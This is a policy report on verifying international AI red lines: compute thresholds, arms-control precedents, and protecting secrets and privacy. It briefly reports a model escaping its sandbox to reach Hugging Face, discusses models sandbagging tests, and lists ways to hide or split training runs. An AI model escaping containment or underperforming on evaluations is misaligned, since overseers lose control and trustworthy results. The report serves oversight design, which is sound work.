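# Reporting and compliance for global AI red lines: how to verify them while protecting secrets and privacy

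## What a global reporting regime for AI would have to do

A global reporting regime for artificial intelligence (AI) would be a set of international rules under which governments and companies disclose facts about the AI systems they build and use, so that others can judge whether everyone keeps to agreed limits. Diplomats usually call those limits red lines. As of December 2026 no such regime exists, though UN officials and a group of governments have asked for something like it. Older fields such as nuclear energy, chemical weapons and civil aviation have working versions of many of its parts.

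Nearly any evidence that could show whether an AI model crosses a red line would also reveal other sensitive information. For example, several countries might agree to ban systems that can copy themselves onto outside computers and keep running there without permission. When a company in one of those countries finishes training a powerful model, a foreign government may want to know whether the model can do this. The evidence would be in the company's test results, training records, staff messages and the model itself. The same files would help a competitor build an equal model or show an attacker where the company's defences are weak. Some of them would contain customers' conversations. The home government may also be using the model for military work that it wants to keep secret.

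Part of this scenario has already happened. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that one of its models had broken out of a sandbox, a sealed environment for testing, and reached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Fifteen US state attorneys general then demanded that the evidence be preserved (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). A ministry in another country that wanted the same evidence would have had no global body to ask.

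### The parties and their interests

The *developer* is the company, laboratory or state agency that trains or runs a model covered by the rules. The *national authority* is the government office that collects reports from developers in its country and deals with the *global body*, a proposed international organisation that would receive reports and judge compliance. The rest of the audience is other states and the public. Each of these parties wants some information and has reasons to withhold other information.

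| Party | Wants to know | Has reason to withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | What the rule requires, and whether competitors obey it | Model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), training methods, known security flaws, customers' data |
| National authority | What developers on its territory are doing | Military and intelligence uses, and anything that would weaken its own industry |
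| Global body | Whether the reports it receives are true and complete | Files that parties handed over in confidence, and the names of informants |
| Other states | Whether a rival or a supplier has crossed a limit | Their own AI programmes, and how they came by their suspicions |
| Public | Whether the systems around them are safe, and who answers for harm | Private conversations and records in developers' systems |

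Some leading AI developers support common rules, even though they have secrets to protect. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told G7 leaders that the world needs an international forum to set accepted testing standards and to analyse capabilities and risks impartially, according to SecurityWeek. On 23 September the heads of major AI firms called for regulation at the UN, where Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned that badly managed AI could endanger humanity as a whole, as AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reported. Developers also have a commercial reason to want common rules, since a company that spends months on safety tests loses ground to one that skips them unless both are bound by the same rule. But asking for testing standards falls well short of agreeing to inspections. The industry is also divided. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) places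 the heads of Nvidia and Meta among those who want to press ahead at full speed.

The national authority has the most awkward role because it supervises the developer at home and answers for it abroad, while its government may regard the developer as a strategic asset. SecurityWeek reports French President Emmanuel Macron's view that democratic countries ultimately want to keep advanced systems out of the hands of authoritarian regimes. A government with that aim will assume that its adversaries may one day read any file it sends to a global body.

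Other states' needs depend on whether they build AI or buy it. A state with leading developers of its own fears that a rival has gained a dangerous lead, and would want to read the rival's technical files for reasons that have little to do with safety. A small state that only buys AI services has more practical worries. At a summit in Barbados in November, an interviewer asked Prime Minister Mia Mottley whether a developer should pay if one of its AI agents hacked a Barbadian bank, and whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to the developer's models in an emergency. She answered yes, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), and added that small states often have no say in the rules that affect them. Her government could use a reliable finding that a model is unsafe without seeing the model's weights.

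### Reporting, verification and enforcement

A *red line* is an agreed limit, which no party may cross, on what AI systems may do or how people may build or use them. Parties would file two kinds of report. A *declaration* is a routine report of facilities, models or activities within the rules, filed on a schedule or before an activity starts. An *incident notice* is a report, due within a fixed time, that something dangerous happened or nearly happened. In the example above, the company would declare that it had trained a new model, tested whether the model could copy itself to outside computers, and found that it could not. If the model had copied itself to an outside computer during the tests, the company would also have to file an incident notice.

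In either kind of report, the party that holds the information gives its own account. *Verification* begins when somebody else gathers and weighs evidence about whether a declaration is true and complete. Completeness is usually harder to check. An inspector can test a statement about one model by examining that model, but a truthful declaration may leave out a second model in another data centre, and the inspector would have to search for that model without being told it exists.

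*Compliance* means that a party keeps to the red lines, reports as required and cooperates with checks. A developer can therefore fall out of compliance without building anything forbidden, for example by filing an incident notice three weeks late. The global body would judge from the evidence whether a party complies, and the evidence will often leave room for doubt. Somebody has to decide beforehand how much doubt is tolerable and who must remove it.

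*Enforcement* is what follows a finding of non-compliance, such as a demand to stop, a loss of rights or a penalty. At the Barbados summit, Mottley wanted conditions of sale to include the power to cut off a model, and Macron argued in a video message that access to markets should depend on agreement to common safety principles, as allAfrica reports. A government could do either alone, but it would have a stronger case, and face less suspicion of protectionism, if a body that others trust had first established the facts.

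A state can agree to one of the three functions without agreeing to the others. It may promise to report without letting anyone check its reports, and a body with excellent inspectors may have no power to impose penalties. If the regime required only reporting, the foreign government in the example would receive the company's description of its own model, passed on by a national authority with a stake in the company's success. That would still be useful, because a false declaration leaves a record that a later leak or accident can contradict. But it would resolve few disputes between governments that already distrust each other.

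### Where matters stand in late 2026

Political attention to AI has grown faster than institutions have. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI during the UN General Assembly's high-level week in 2026, up from three in 2017.

The UN has two new bodies for AI, but neither has inspectors or the power to require a state to file a declaration. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments together with companies, researchers and civil society, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses the evidence on risks and benefits. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) traces both in part to a report by the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI. When the Dialogue first met, in Geneva on 6 and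 7 July, the Panel warned in a preliminary report that safeguards are failing to keep pace with capabilities, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026). In *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (2026), Finlay and the Costa Rican technology minister Paula Bogantes Zamora count 170 participating countries. They want developers to release new systems only after independent tests against agreed thresholds. They also point out that the Panel's evidence has no formal channel into the Dialogue's negotiations, which are next scheduled for May 2027.

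In *HRC63* (2026), his opening statement to the Human Rights Council on 7 September, UN High Commissioner for Human Rights Volker Türk asked as a minimum for "agreed red lines" among the countries that host AI and those in its supply chains, and for "independent verification". Including supply chains would bring in the states that make advanced chips and the machines that produce them, whether or not those states have large AI developers. CNA's *UN calls for 'urgent action' to rein in AI* (2026) reported that Türk sent a letter to governments and AI developers a week later. He spoke for his office, and a High Commissioner's appeal creates no duties. Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI 'red lines'* (2026) reported that states were bringing competing proposals of their own to the Council.

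Heads of government took up part of the idea two weeks later. Leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission backed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), a joint appeal about frontier models, the most advanced ones at any given time. They called for mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (Hindustan Times, 2026) adds that they sought shared reporting of incidents and that the UN might back the new institution. In Washington, by contrast, President Donald Trump gathered leading executives that same month, and they signed an agreement that relies mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times.

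The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which Macron hosted on 9 November, is the most detailed of the year's texts and the only one of these international appeals that companies signed alongside governments. The full text is in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Developers commit to disclosing their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to maintaining mechanisms that can shut a model down, including during training and internal use. Policy makers commit to offering whistleblowers secure and confidential channels. All signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format. They also recognise the value of classifying incidents in a common way and sharing them promptly, and speak of exploring "whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

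The wording on verification is noticeably looser. Signatories name verification among the areas that need "tangible and immediate results", yet none of their three commitments provides for a verifier. The closest provision is for outside evaluation, which developers promise to support "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and consistent with existing practices. A developer could cite this wording to justify declining a particular evaluation. The French group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks teeth, and Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, notes that it sets no shared risk limits. Without such limits, there is no red line in the sense above, and so nothing definite to verify.

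Coverage is a further weakness. The first reports listed six states and ten companies as signatories. The Dutch government's list has nine of each, including Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and by 23 November Macron was claiming 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. On 10 November Stanciuc listed the United States, China, Google and Meta as non-signatories, although the US Treasury Secretary had joined the discussions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have therefore promised strict compliance with safety standards under the oversight of "competent national authorities", even though the government of the country where they are based has made no commitment.

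At the close of the Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for managing AI risks with independent and credible oversight. He also asked for more openness about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that he suggested countries begin by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he told the Security Council the next day that the framework would need common methods to evaluate and verify risks. He compared AI with aviation, medicine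 and nuclear energy, which he said had earned public trust because governments held the makers to account.

Guterres set the one-year deadline himself, and he leaves office at the end of December. He called on member states to begin discussions. The summit's formal outcome, the Bridgetown Call to Action, urges investment in AI capacity in the Global South. This would help more countries test systems themselves, but it wouldn't give anyone access to a laboratory.

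None of these initiatives legally binds a state or a company, and none gives anybody a right to inspect. The Dutch government rightly files the Paris text under diplomatic statements, since a signatory that ignores it risks embarrassment but no legal penalty. Some national and regional laws do require reporting, but only within their own jurisdictions. The events of 2026 have produced fairly wide agreement that somebody independent should check compliance, but the governments that agree mostly do not host the largest developers. Guterres said in Bridgetown that the capacity to turn AI into weapons lies with two countries and a limited number of companies. A regime without those countries could collect many declarations and still miss the models that worry people most.

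### The tasks of a regime

To answer the foreign government in the opening example, negotiators would first have to define the red line precisely enough to test whether a model has crossed it. A red line against models "able to copy themselves", for example, would have to specify on what computers, with what help and how often. Negotiators would then have to decide what evidence the national authority, the global body and a rival state may each see, which need not be the same for all three. Weapons inspectors have long worked in places with secrets they were not supposed to learn, so the terms of their access are the obvious precedent to study first.

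With those terms in place, national authorities could start collecting declarations and incident notices and passing on what the global body needs. Evaluators would visit developers to check the paperwork against the systems and what staff know. For facts too sensitive to show even to evaluators, engineers would have to supply technical proofs that establish a claim without revealing the underlying data. Throughout, the regime would have to protect users whose conversations appear in the evidence and employees who report that a declaration is false.

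The global body would also have to publish enough for outsiders to judge its work, and mark its redactions. It would need a procedure for cases where a developer refuses entry, or where one state accuses another of a breach and the accused denies it. What states are willing to sign will depend largely on how much of this is feasible with present methods and how many secrets each check would expose.

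## Writing a red line so that compliance can be checked

People discussing AI and biological weapons often speak of "meaningful uplift", the extra help a model might give someone who wants to make such a weapon. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) points out that the phrase identifies a real concern but lacks the numbers needed for consistent enforcement. Two regulators could read the same test results and disagree about whether a model had crossed the line. Arms control negotiators try to prevent such disputes by defining their terms at length. START I, the 1991 treaty that cut American and Soviet strategic nuclear forces, had 124 definitions, according to Deep Cuts' *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions*.

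### The elements of a checkable rule

Before anyone can report on a red line, its text must specify who must report, what observable quantity or event counts, how much of it is too much, when the report is due, how to add up activities that a party has split into smaller ones, and how much doubt about compliance the other parties will accept.

In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) imagines the United States and China promising not to carry out any training run above a set amount of computation without declaring it in advance and letting the other side monitor it. The treaty would bind the two states, but a company might own the model, rent the chips from a cloud provider and run them in a third country. Daley proposes that national law bind laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large computing clusters. The treaty would still need to make one of them responsible for each declaration,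 because otherwise each might assume that another had filed it.

The observable quantity is often a proxy for what worries the parties. The SALT agreements of the 1970s counted missile launchers because satellites could in theory detect them. Counting warheads would have required on-site inspections, which Moscow refused, as the Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* explains. Daley's agreement similarly uses computation as a proxy for dangerous capability. He also wants declarations before training starts, because the developer may already have copied the finished model by the time a later report arrives. An advance declaration describes a plan, however, so the rules should also require the developer to update it when the plan changes.

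The red line against self-copying models also needs an observable event and a threshold. The event might be that a model in a standard test network, without human help, installs a working copy of itself on a computer it has no permission to use. The threshold might be one success in 100 attempts. A series of 100 tests would miss a model that succeeds at that rate about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37), and testers would need about 300 tests to reduce that risk to 5%. Negotiators would have to decide how many tests without a success are enough, and whether several copies of the model working together count as one attempt or many.

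A definition this exact can miss part of the danger that prompted it. A model that fails the standard test might still copy itself in a way the test's designers never considered. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, one participant said that the more concrete a red line is, "the more decoupled it becomes" from the abstract risk behind it. The participants disagreed about whether red lines work at all. A former researcher at a leading laboratory called them "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Despite this drawback, an exact definition may be worth using between rival states, since a government will more readily accept a foreign inspector who has little room for interpretation.

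### Four kinds of red line

Most of the red lines under discussion restrict the computation used to train a model, the release of untested models, what a model can do, or what people do with it. A checker would have to see very different things for each kind.

| Kind of red line | What a checker must establish | What outsiders can see | What needs the host's cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on training compute | How many operations went into one model | Large data centres, their power use, purchases and shipments of chips | Records of what the chips did |
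| Required tests before deployment | That a proper test took place before release, on the model that customers receive | The release date and any published results | Test records, and enough access to match the tested model with the released one |
| Banned capability | What the model can do when testers try hard to bring it out | The behaviour of models on public sale | Unreleased models, and versions without safeguards |
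| Banned use | What people ask of the model, and for what purpose | Visible harm, complaints and leaks | Users' requests, and facts about who they are |

Before a model's release, the compute limit is the only one of these rules that a foreign government could check even roughly on its own. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes how a state could look for the heat of a data centre in infrared satellite images, monitor electricity use, and search customs and financial records for large purchases of chips. A party could hide a data centre by building underground or pumping the heat into a lake, and hide its chip purchases by using shell companies. Energy readings give only a rough estimate of the number of operations.

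A harder problem is that the same data centre can be used to train a new model one month and to run existing models for customers the next. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, doubt that power consumption would distinguish these uses if a well-resourced state tried to disguise them. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judge that states cannot yet verify rules on data-centre computation but could after five years of serious effort. Scher and Thiergart are somewhat more hopeful about the near term, because inspectors with extensive physical access can often make up for missing technology.

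A duty to test before deployment is easy to report on, since a test has a date, a tester and a result. Checking the report requires access to the model. Scher and Thiergart name three difficulties: making sure that the testers have the right model, protecting both sides' secrets during the test, and making the test good enough for its result to be informative. If testers can't confirm which model they have, a developer could submit a harmless version and release another. The duty also comes too late for dangers that arise during testing, such as the OpenAI model's escape from its sandbox.

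Evaluators need still deeper access to enforce a ban on a capability, because a model's safeguards may hide what it could do without them. Harack and colleagues also discuss sandbagging, in which a model performs below its ability in a test. The calculation above, with its 300 clean tests, assumes that the model performs as well as it can every time. If it does not, extra tests add little confidence.

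When a red line bans a use, evidence about the model may not show whether anyone has broken it. Harack and colleagues describe a security professional and a criminal who send a model identical questions about hacking. Neither the model nor an inspector who saw only the questions could tell them apart. The inspector would need to know who the users were and what they did next, which makes this the most intrusive kind of rule for ordinary people.

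National law offers negotiators limited help with these choices. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that when these jurisdictions prohibit anything about general-purpose AI, they mostly prohibit uses. The international debate focuses on capabilities, and on requiring developers to show before release that a model lacks dangerous ones. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a civil-society campaign, reports convergence on six areas: mass manipulation, children's safety, loss of control, help with weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyber capabilities and lethal autonomous weapons. Negotiators who agree on an area must still decide what kind of rule to write. For cyberattacks, they could ban models that can carry them out, which requires tests of models, or ban the attacks themselves, which requires evidence about users.

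### Counting the operations in a training run

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that chips perform while training a model. The usual estimate is:

operations = chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips actually achieve, which is well below 100% because they spend time waiting for data. Suppose a developer uses 20,000 chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second each, at 40% utilisation, for 90 days (7,776,000 seconds):

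20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 6.2 × 10²⁵

If the threshold is 10²⁶ operations, the 90-day run stays below it. At 8 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, the cluster would cross the threshold after 12.5 million seconds, or about 145 days. A developer that truthfully declared a 90-day run and then let it continue for two more months would cross the threshold during the extension.

The result depends heavily on figures that outsiders can't easily confirm. The same 90 days would produce slightly more than 10²⁶ operations if utilisation were 65%, or if the developer also used about 12,200 chips that it hadn't declared. Many AI chips also perform roughly twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so the parties would have to agree on how to count each format.

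Suppose the developer does three such runs in three countries and pools the results into one model. Each run is below the threshold, but together they total about 1.9 × 10²⁶ operations. The developer has complied if the limit applies to each run, but has used nearly twice the permitted amount if it applies to each model. Each national authority would see one permissible run, so only a body that receives all three declarations could calculate the total. Scher and Thiergart expect that a state evading a limit would spread its training over many sites, each with perhaps 5,000 chips, and conclude that even fairly small data centres may need monitoring.

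To settle whether a model exceeds the threshold, a declaration would need to contain:

- the developer responsible, and whoever will control the finished model;
- an identifier for the model and for any earlier model that it builds on or learns from;
- the number, type and location of the chips, with their peak speed in the number format used;
- the start date and the planned end date;
- the expected utilisation, followed later by a measured total of operations;
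- any other run, at any site, whose results will go into the same model;
- the operations already spent on earlier stages and those planned for later ones.

The filing would not need to contain the model's weights or architecture, the training data, the source code, customers' names or anyone's conversations. Test results would matter for a rule about capabilities, but this calculation doesn't use them. Utilisation is the most sensitive figure in the filing because it shows competitors how efficiently a developer runs its chips. The developer might prefer to file only the total and let a checker confirm it on site.

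Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting" as a way to rule out undeclared runs. A data centre keeps a register of its chips' work, lets checkers test the entries, and shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run. Hardware that measures computation might one day generate the register.

In the example, 10²⁶ operations take about 69 million chip-hours. A developer with one 20,000-chip centre has about 175 million chip-hours a year, so it would have to account for at least 106 million of them, or 60%, to rule out a hidden run of that size within the year. If it had three such centres and could combine their unexplained hours, it would have to account for 87%. These shares assume 40% utilisation, and a cautious checker would assume higher utilisation and require the developer to account for a larger share.

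### Why a compute threshold goes out of date

Compute is a useful proxy because models trained with more of it have generally been more capable. The relation weakens as algorithms improve, since developers can then get the same capability with less compute. A threshold that catches only the most advanced models in one year may miss equally capable ones a few years later.

The strictest detailed proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), is meant to leave a wide margin for this. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The example cluster would reach the banned level in about 35 hours. The agreement would also bar anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, outside a monitored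 facility. At the speed and utilisation assumed above, 16 H100s would need about 18 days to reach 10²² operations and five years to reach 10²⁴. The chip limit would thus make a banned run very slow for anyone with a single unmonitored cluster, but it would not stop smaller runs from going ahead without the required approval.

Even such low limits leave room for progress. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an investigation of the algorithmic innovations behind two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Around half of them took about 10²¹ operations or fewer to develop, on hardware equal to fewer than eight H100s. Scher considers clusters of that size effectively undetectable. The draft agreement therefore restricts some AI research as well as computation. The research restrictions have no numerical threshold, and checking them would depend on interviews, informants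 and code reviews.

Developers can also let a model work longer on each problem, which takes more computation when people use it. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) estimates that raising this computation to 100 to 1,000 times its most efficient level usually cuts the training computation needed for the same performance by a factor of about 100. On that estimate, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations could perform like one trained with 10²⁶, and a count of training operations would not reflect the higher performance.

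Pistillo and Villalobos propose counting rules for several such techniques. They would count fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on selected data, once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. For a model that learns from an older one, they suggest multiplying the training compute by up to ten to account for the savings. If the example run had involved such learning, it could count as up to 6.2 × 10²⁶ operations and exceed the threshold. But they acknowledge that their estimates rest on experiments that were not designed to measure these savings. If a treaty included such multipliers, parties could also dispute them in every declaration.

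Revising the threshold is the simpler way to account for better algorithms. If algorithms became twice as efficient, the parties could halve the limit to 5 × 10²⁵, and the example run would cross it after about 72 days. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) discuss an alternative called "effective compute", which adjusts the raw count for algorithmic improvements. It would track capability more closely, but a checker would need some information about the developer's algorithms, and the declaration above doesn't include any.

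If every party had to ratify each change to the threshold, the new number could be obsolete before ratification was complete. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission amend its threshold as technology develops, and Scher and colleagues propose requiring only a small number of states to modify their agreement. A global treaty could fix the method and a timetable for reviews, and let a technical body lower the threshold by a limited amount unless enough states object. States would then know roughly what they were signing. Frequent cuts would still bring smaller developers and clusters under the rule, and those are harder to find.

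### How much doubt to accept

Governments cannot determine by measurement how much doubt they should accept. They argued about this in the nuclear test-ban talks of 1958 to 1963. Seismographs could detect many underground explosions but could not always distinguish them from earthquakes, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors each year. According to the National Academies' *Nuclear Test Bans*, it proposed criteria in 1960 that would have led to about 20 visits a year in the Soviet Union, and in 1961 it asked for between 12 and 20. The Soviet Union was willing to accept three visits a year.

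The gap then narrowed, with some confusion. In his *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, President Kennedy (1963) wrote that his negotiator had mentioned eight to ten inspections, but Khrushchev had understood two to four. By February 1963 the United States was asking for seven and the Soviet Union was still offering two or three, according to TIME's *World Test Ban Chronology*.

American and British negotiators held that scientific fact and detection capability must determine the number of inspection visits, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere*. New technical information helped Washington lower its demand. But there was no seismological reason why seven visits would be enough and five too few, and Kennedy's own officials disagreed about how many they needed. Some participants thought five was the logical compromise,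 but according to the National Academies, neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev felt politically secure enough to propose it. Kennedy faced opposition from the military, the weapons laboratories and members of Congress, while Khrushchev told Western visitors that he had used up his political credit in getting his colleagues to agree to three.

The quota was the main obstacle, though the sides also disagreed about the size of the area open to inspectors, the make-up of the teams and the number of automatic seismic stations. In July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew his offer, saying that the West would use inspections for espionage. The treaty signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, where each side trusted its own means of detection, but left underground tests legal.

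In *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980*, the political scientist Nancy Gallagher (1990) argues that judging whether others are cooperating is a political problem in its own right. She says states agree on verification when the important players at home and abroad want an arms control accord and believe that workable checks will not burden them too much. In her account, talks fail partly because checks between adversaries add to the temptation to cheat or spy, and partly because opponents of an agreement make the real difficulties worse to block it.

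One such difficulty was that a tester could muffle an explosion in a huge underground cavity. Calculations suggested that this could weaken the seismic signal by a factor of 100 or more, and opponents of a ban in Washington took this as conclusive proof that nobody could verify one. Daley, who draws on Gallagher's work, points out that the effect was real but that its practical importance depended on uncertain assumptions about geology, construction and containment. Supporters of a ban could answer that such a test would be hard to carry out and that a country caught doing it would face serious consequences. The evidence limited what either side could plausibly say, but it did not settle how much risk was tolerable. Daley expects similar arguments over AI, where an opponent of a treaty could present any imaginable way of cheating as proof that the whole agreement is unverifiable.

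In the 1970s, American officials asked for "adequate" verification, which the Reagan administration replaced with a stricter standard, "effective" verification. The New Paradigms Forum's *FMCT Verification* recounts that Paul Nitze, a US negotiator in the 1980s, took "effective" to mean detecting any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side its benefit. Even this stricter standard did not require certainty, and Harack and colleagues note that no agreement in history has been perfectly verifiable.

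Setting a numerical standard for detection is still a political decision. *The politics of verification*, a 1985 chapter from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, asks whether a regime should have a 90% chance of detecting a secret nuclear test, or whether 30% would be enough to deter one, and concludes that there is no objective answer. It also describes a proposal to end the production of nuclear explosives, under which monitors might miss secret production equal to 1% of the American stockpile a year. That was enough material for at least 1,000 weapons, so even though 1% looks cautious, any president would have found it hard to defend to the Senate.

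The 30% figure is more reassuring for nuclear tests than it would be for AI. A state that develops warheads usually wants a series of tests, and if each has an independent 30% chance of being detected, the chance of detecting at least one of seven tests is about 92% (1 − 0.7⁷). An AI developer may need only one forbidden training run, because it can then copy the model. The parties to an AI agreement would therefore have reason to want a higher chance of detecting each violation, and to want it detected before the run ends.

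The parties might, for example, require a 90% chance of detecting an undeclared run within 60 days of its start. After 60 days, a run on the 20,000-chip cluster would be about 41% of the way to 10²⁶ operations, leaving time to intervene. A run on 100,000 of the same chips would cross that threshold after 29 days. The parties would have to pay for faster detection, limit the size of unmonitored clusters, or accept that they might learn of the largest runs a month after they cross the threshold.

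## Deciding who may see what

A developer can back up its declaration of a training run with records of chip use, then with a visit to the data centre, and finally with the training code. Each step removes some doubt but exposes more information unrelated to the red line. Governments are unlikely to accept these steps until they know who will see which records.

### Five classes of sensitive information

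The records fall into five classes: state secrets, trade secrets, information that is dangerous in itself, users' personal data and staff's personal data. Secrecy protects different people in each class, so different people can waive it. One document may belong to several classes, and a regime can treat its parts separately. For example, the transcript of a test in which a model breaks into a network could reveal how the developer tests its models, an unpatched flaw in someone's software and an employee's name.

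State secrets protect a country's security, or sometimes only its government's. A data centre may run intelligence analysis next to commercial work, and a foreign inspector could learn how much computing power the armed forces can call on. A government's claim that inspections would endanger security is hard to test, because the evidence is secret too and the motives for such claims vary. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) quotes the British Admiralty, which opposed disarmament inspections in 1932 because some stocks of war material had fallen to a "dangerously low level". The shortage was embarrassing, but an enemy could also have exploited it. In the 1980s, Soviet leaders concluded that their own military resisted inspections largely to hide waste and incompetence, and that exposure would hardly change the balance of power.

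A reviewer can therefore ask what the information would let an adversary do that it cannot already do. Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, points out that telling inspectors where a base is gives nothing away if commercial satellite images already show it. A state with a real secret can often suggest another way to answer the inspectors' question, so refusing to consider any alternative is more suspicious than refusing access to one place.

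Trade secrets belong to the developer, although its home government may defend them for the sake of the national economy. A competitor that learned how to train a model with half the usual compute would save a great deal of money. According to *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023), West German officials feared in 1967 that the Soviet Union would use inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for industrial espionage. To test a developer's claim that information is a trade secret, a reviewer can ask what a competitor would gain from it and whether the developer restricts it among its own staff and suppliers. A failed safety test would usually not qualify, because news of it may hurt the share price but does not help anyone build a rival model.

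Other information is dangerous in almost anyone's hands, such as an unfixed security flaw or a prompt that makes a model explain how to produce a nerve agent. Secrecy here protects the public, so the developer should not be free to waive it. The danger usually comes from the working details, so a reviewer can ask whether a summary without them would be safe to share, and whether a fix will make secrecy unnecessary. A developer that withholds even the number of its serious flaws is probably protecting its reputation.

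Scher and colleagues would extend this class to research that makes powerful models much cheaper to train. Their draft treaty forbids parties to publish or teach the research it prohibits. They cite as a precedent the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information on certain nuclear topics secret by default until a commission released it. Under such a default, outsiders would find it hard to tell whether a result was kept secret because it was dangerous or because it was inconvenient.

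Users are rarely present when a developer and an inspector argue over access to their conversations. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) lists several leaks of user data. The Chinese developer DeepSeek left a database with over a million log entries, including chat histories, open to anyone online. Data brokers reportedly sold chatbot transcripts containing patient information that health workers had typed in. If inspectors collected conversations, those could leak too. A developer can reasonably refuse to hand over conversations, but privacy is a poor reason to withhold a count of users who asked for help with malware, because the count identifies nobody unless it is very small.

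Staff data includes names, roles, messages and interview notes. A foreign intelligence service could use a list of key researchers to recruit or threaten them, and an employer could use interview notes to punish someone who spoke frankly. In their draft, Scher and colleagues suggest interviewing people who have worked on restricted topics and keeping track of where they work now. They estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 researchers in total. A register of that size would be practical to keep, but a spy would want it. Staff data is kept secret to protect employees, so a reviewer should ask them about sharing it. If an engineer is willing to be interviewed but her employer refuses, citing her privacy, the employer is probably protecting something else.

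### When enough transparency is too much

Even when every claim of secrecy is honest, two states may be unable to find a level of openness that suits both. Coe and Vaynman explain why with a model of two states. One could arm in secret, while the other could watch it, arm in response or attack. Both would be better off if the first state agreed not to arm and the second rewarded it with better terms in their other disputes. The first state will keep the bargain only if cheating does not pay. Leaving out the discount on future payoffs, the condition is:

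(s + d × (1 − s)) × R ≥ s × G − k

Here *s* is the chance that a secret arms programme succeeds within a given period, and *d* is the chance that monitors detect a programme that has not yet succeeded. The left side is the expected loss from cheating, which equals the chance that the programme is revealed, through success or detection, times the reward *R* that the cheater then forfeits. On the right, *G* is the gain from having the new weapons and *k* is the cost of trying to get them.

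Suppose *R* is 5, *G* is 10 and *k* is 0.2. If a secret programme has a 20% chance of success in each period, monitors need a 20% chance of detecting it. If the chance of success is 40%, they need a 60% chance of detecting it. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement, and it rises with how quickly a cheat can succeed.

When satellites and spies can meet the transparency requirement, the states can make a deal without inspections. Otherwise the first state has to allow inspections, and the second learns things that would help it in a war. Beyond a certain level of openness, the second state would gain more from exploiting what it has learned than from keeping the deal. Coe and Vaynman call this limit the security requirement. A deal with inspections is possible only if the transparency requirement does not exceed this limit. In the example, the states need a 60% chance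 of detection, so they cannot agree if inspections that give a 50% chance already reveal enough to make an attack worthwhile.

If inspections revealed nothing except compliance, the two states in the model could reach a deal however strong the temptation to cheat, because they could add inspections until cheating was no longer worthwhile. Distrust would make checking more expensive but would not rule out a deal. The model assumes that monitors never raise false alarms. Coe and Vaynman say that a modest rate of false alarms would make little difference, but that a high rate would make a deal hard to sustain because a state might be punished despite complying. This matters for AI because permitted and forbidden work can look much the same from outside.

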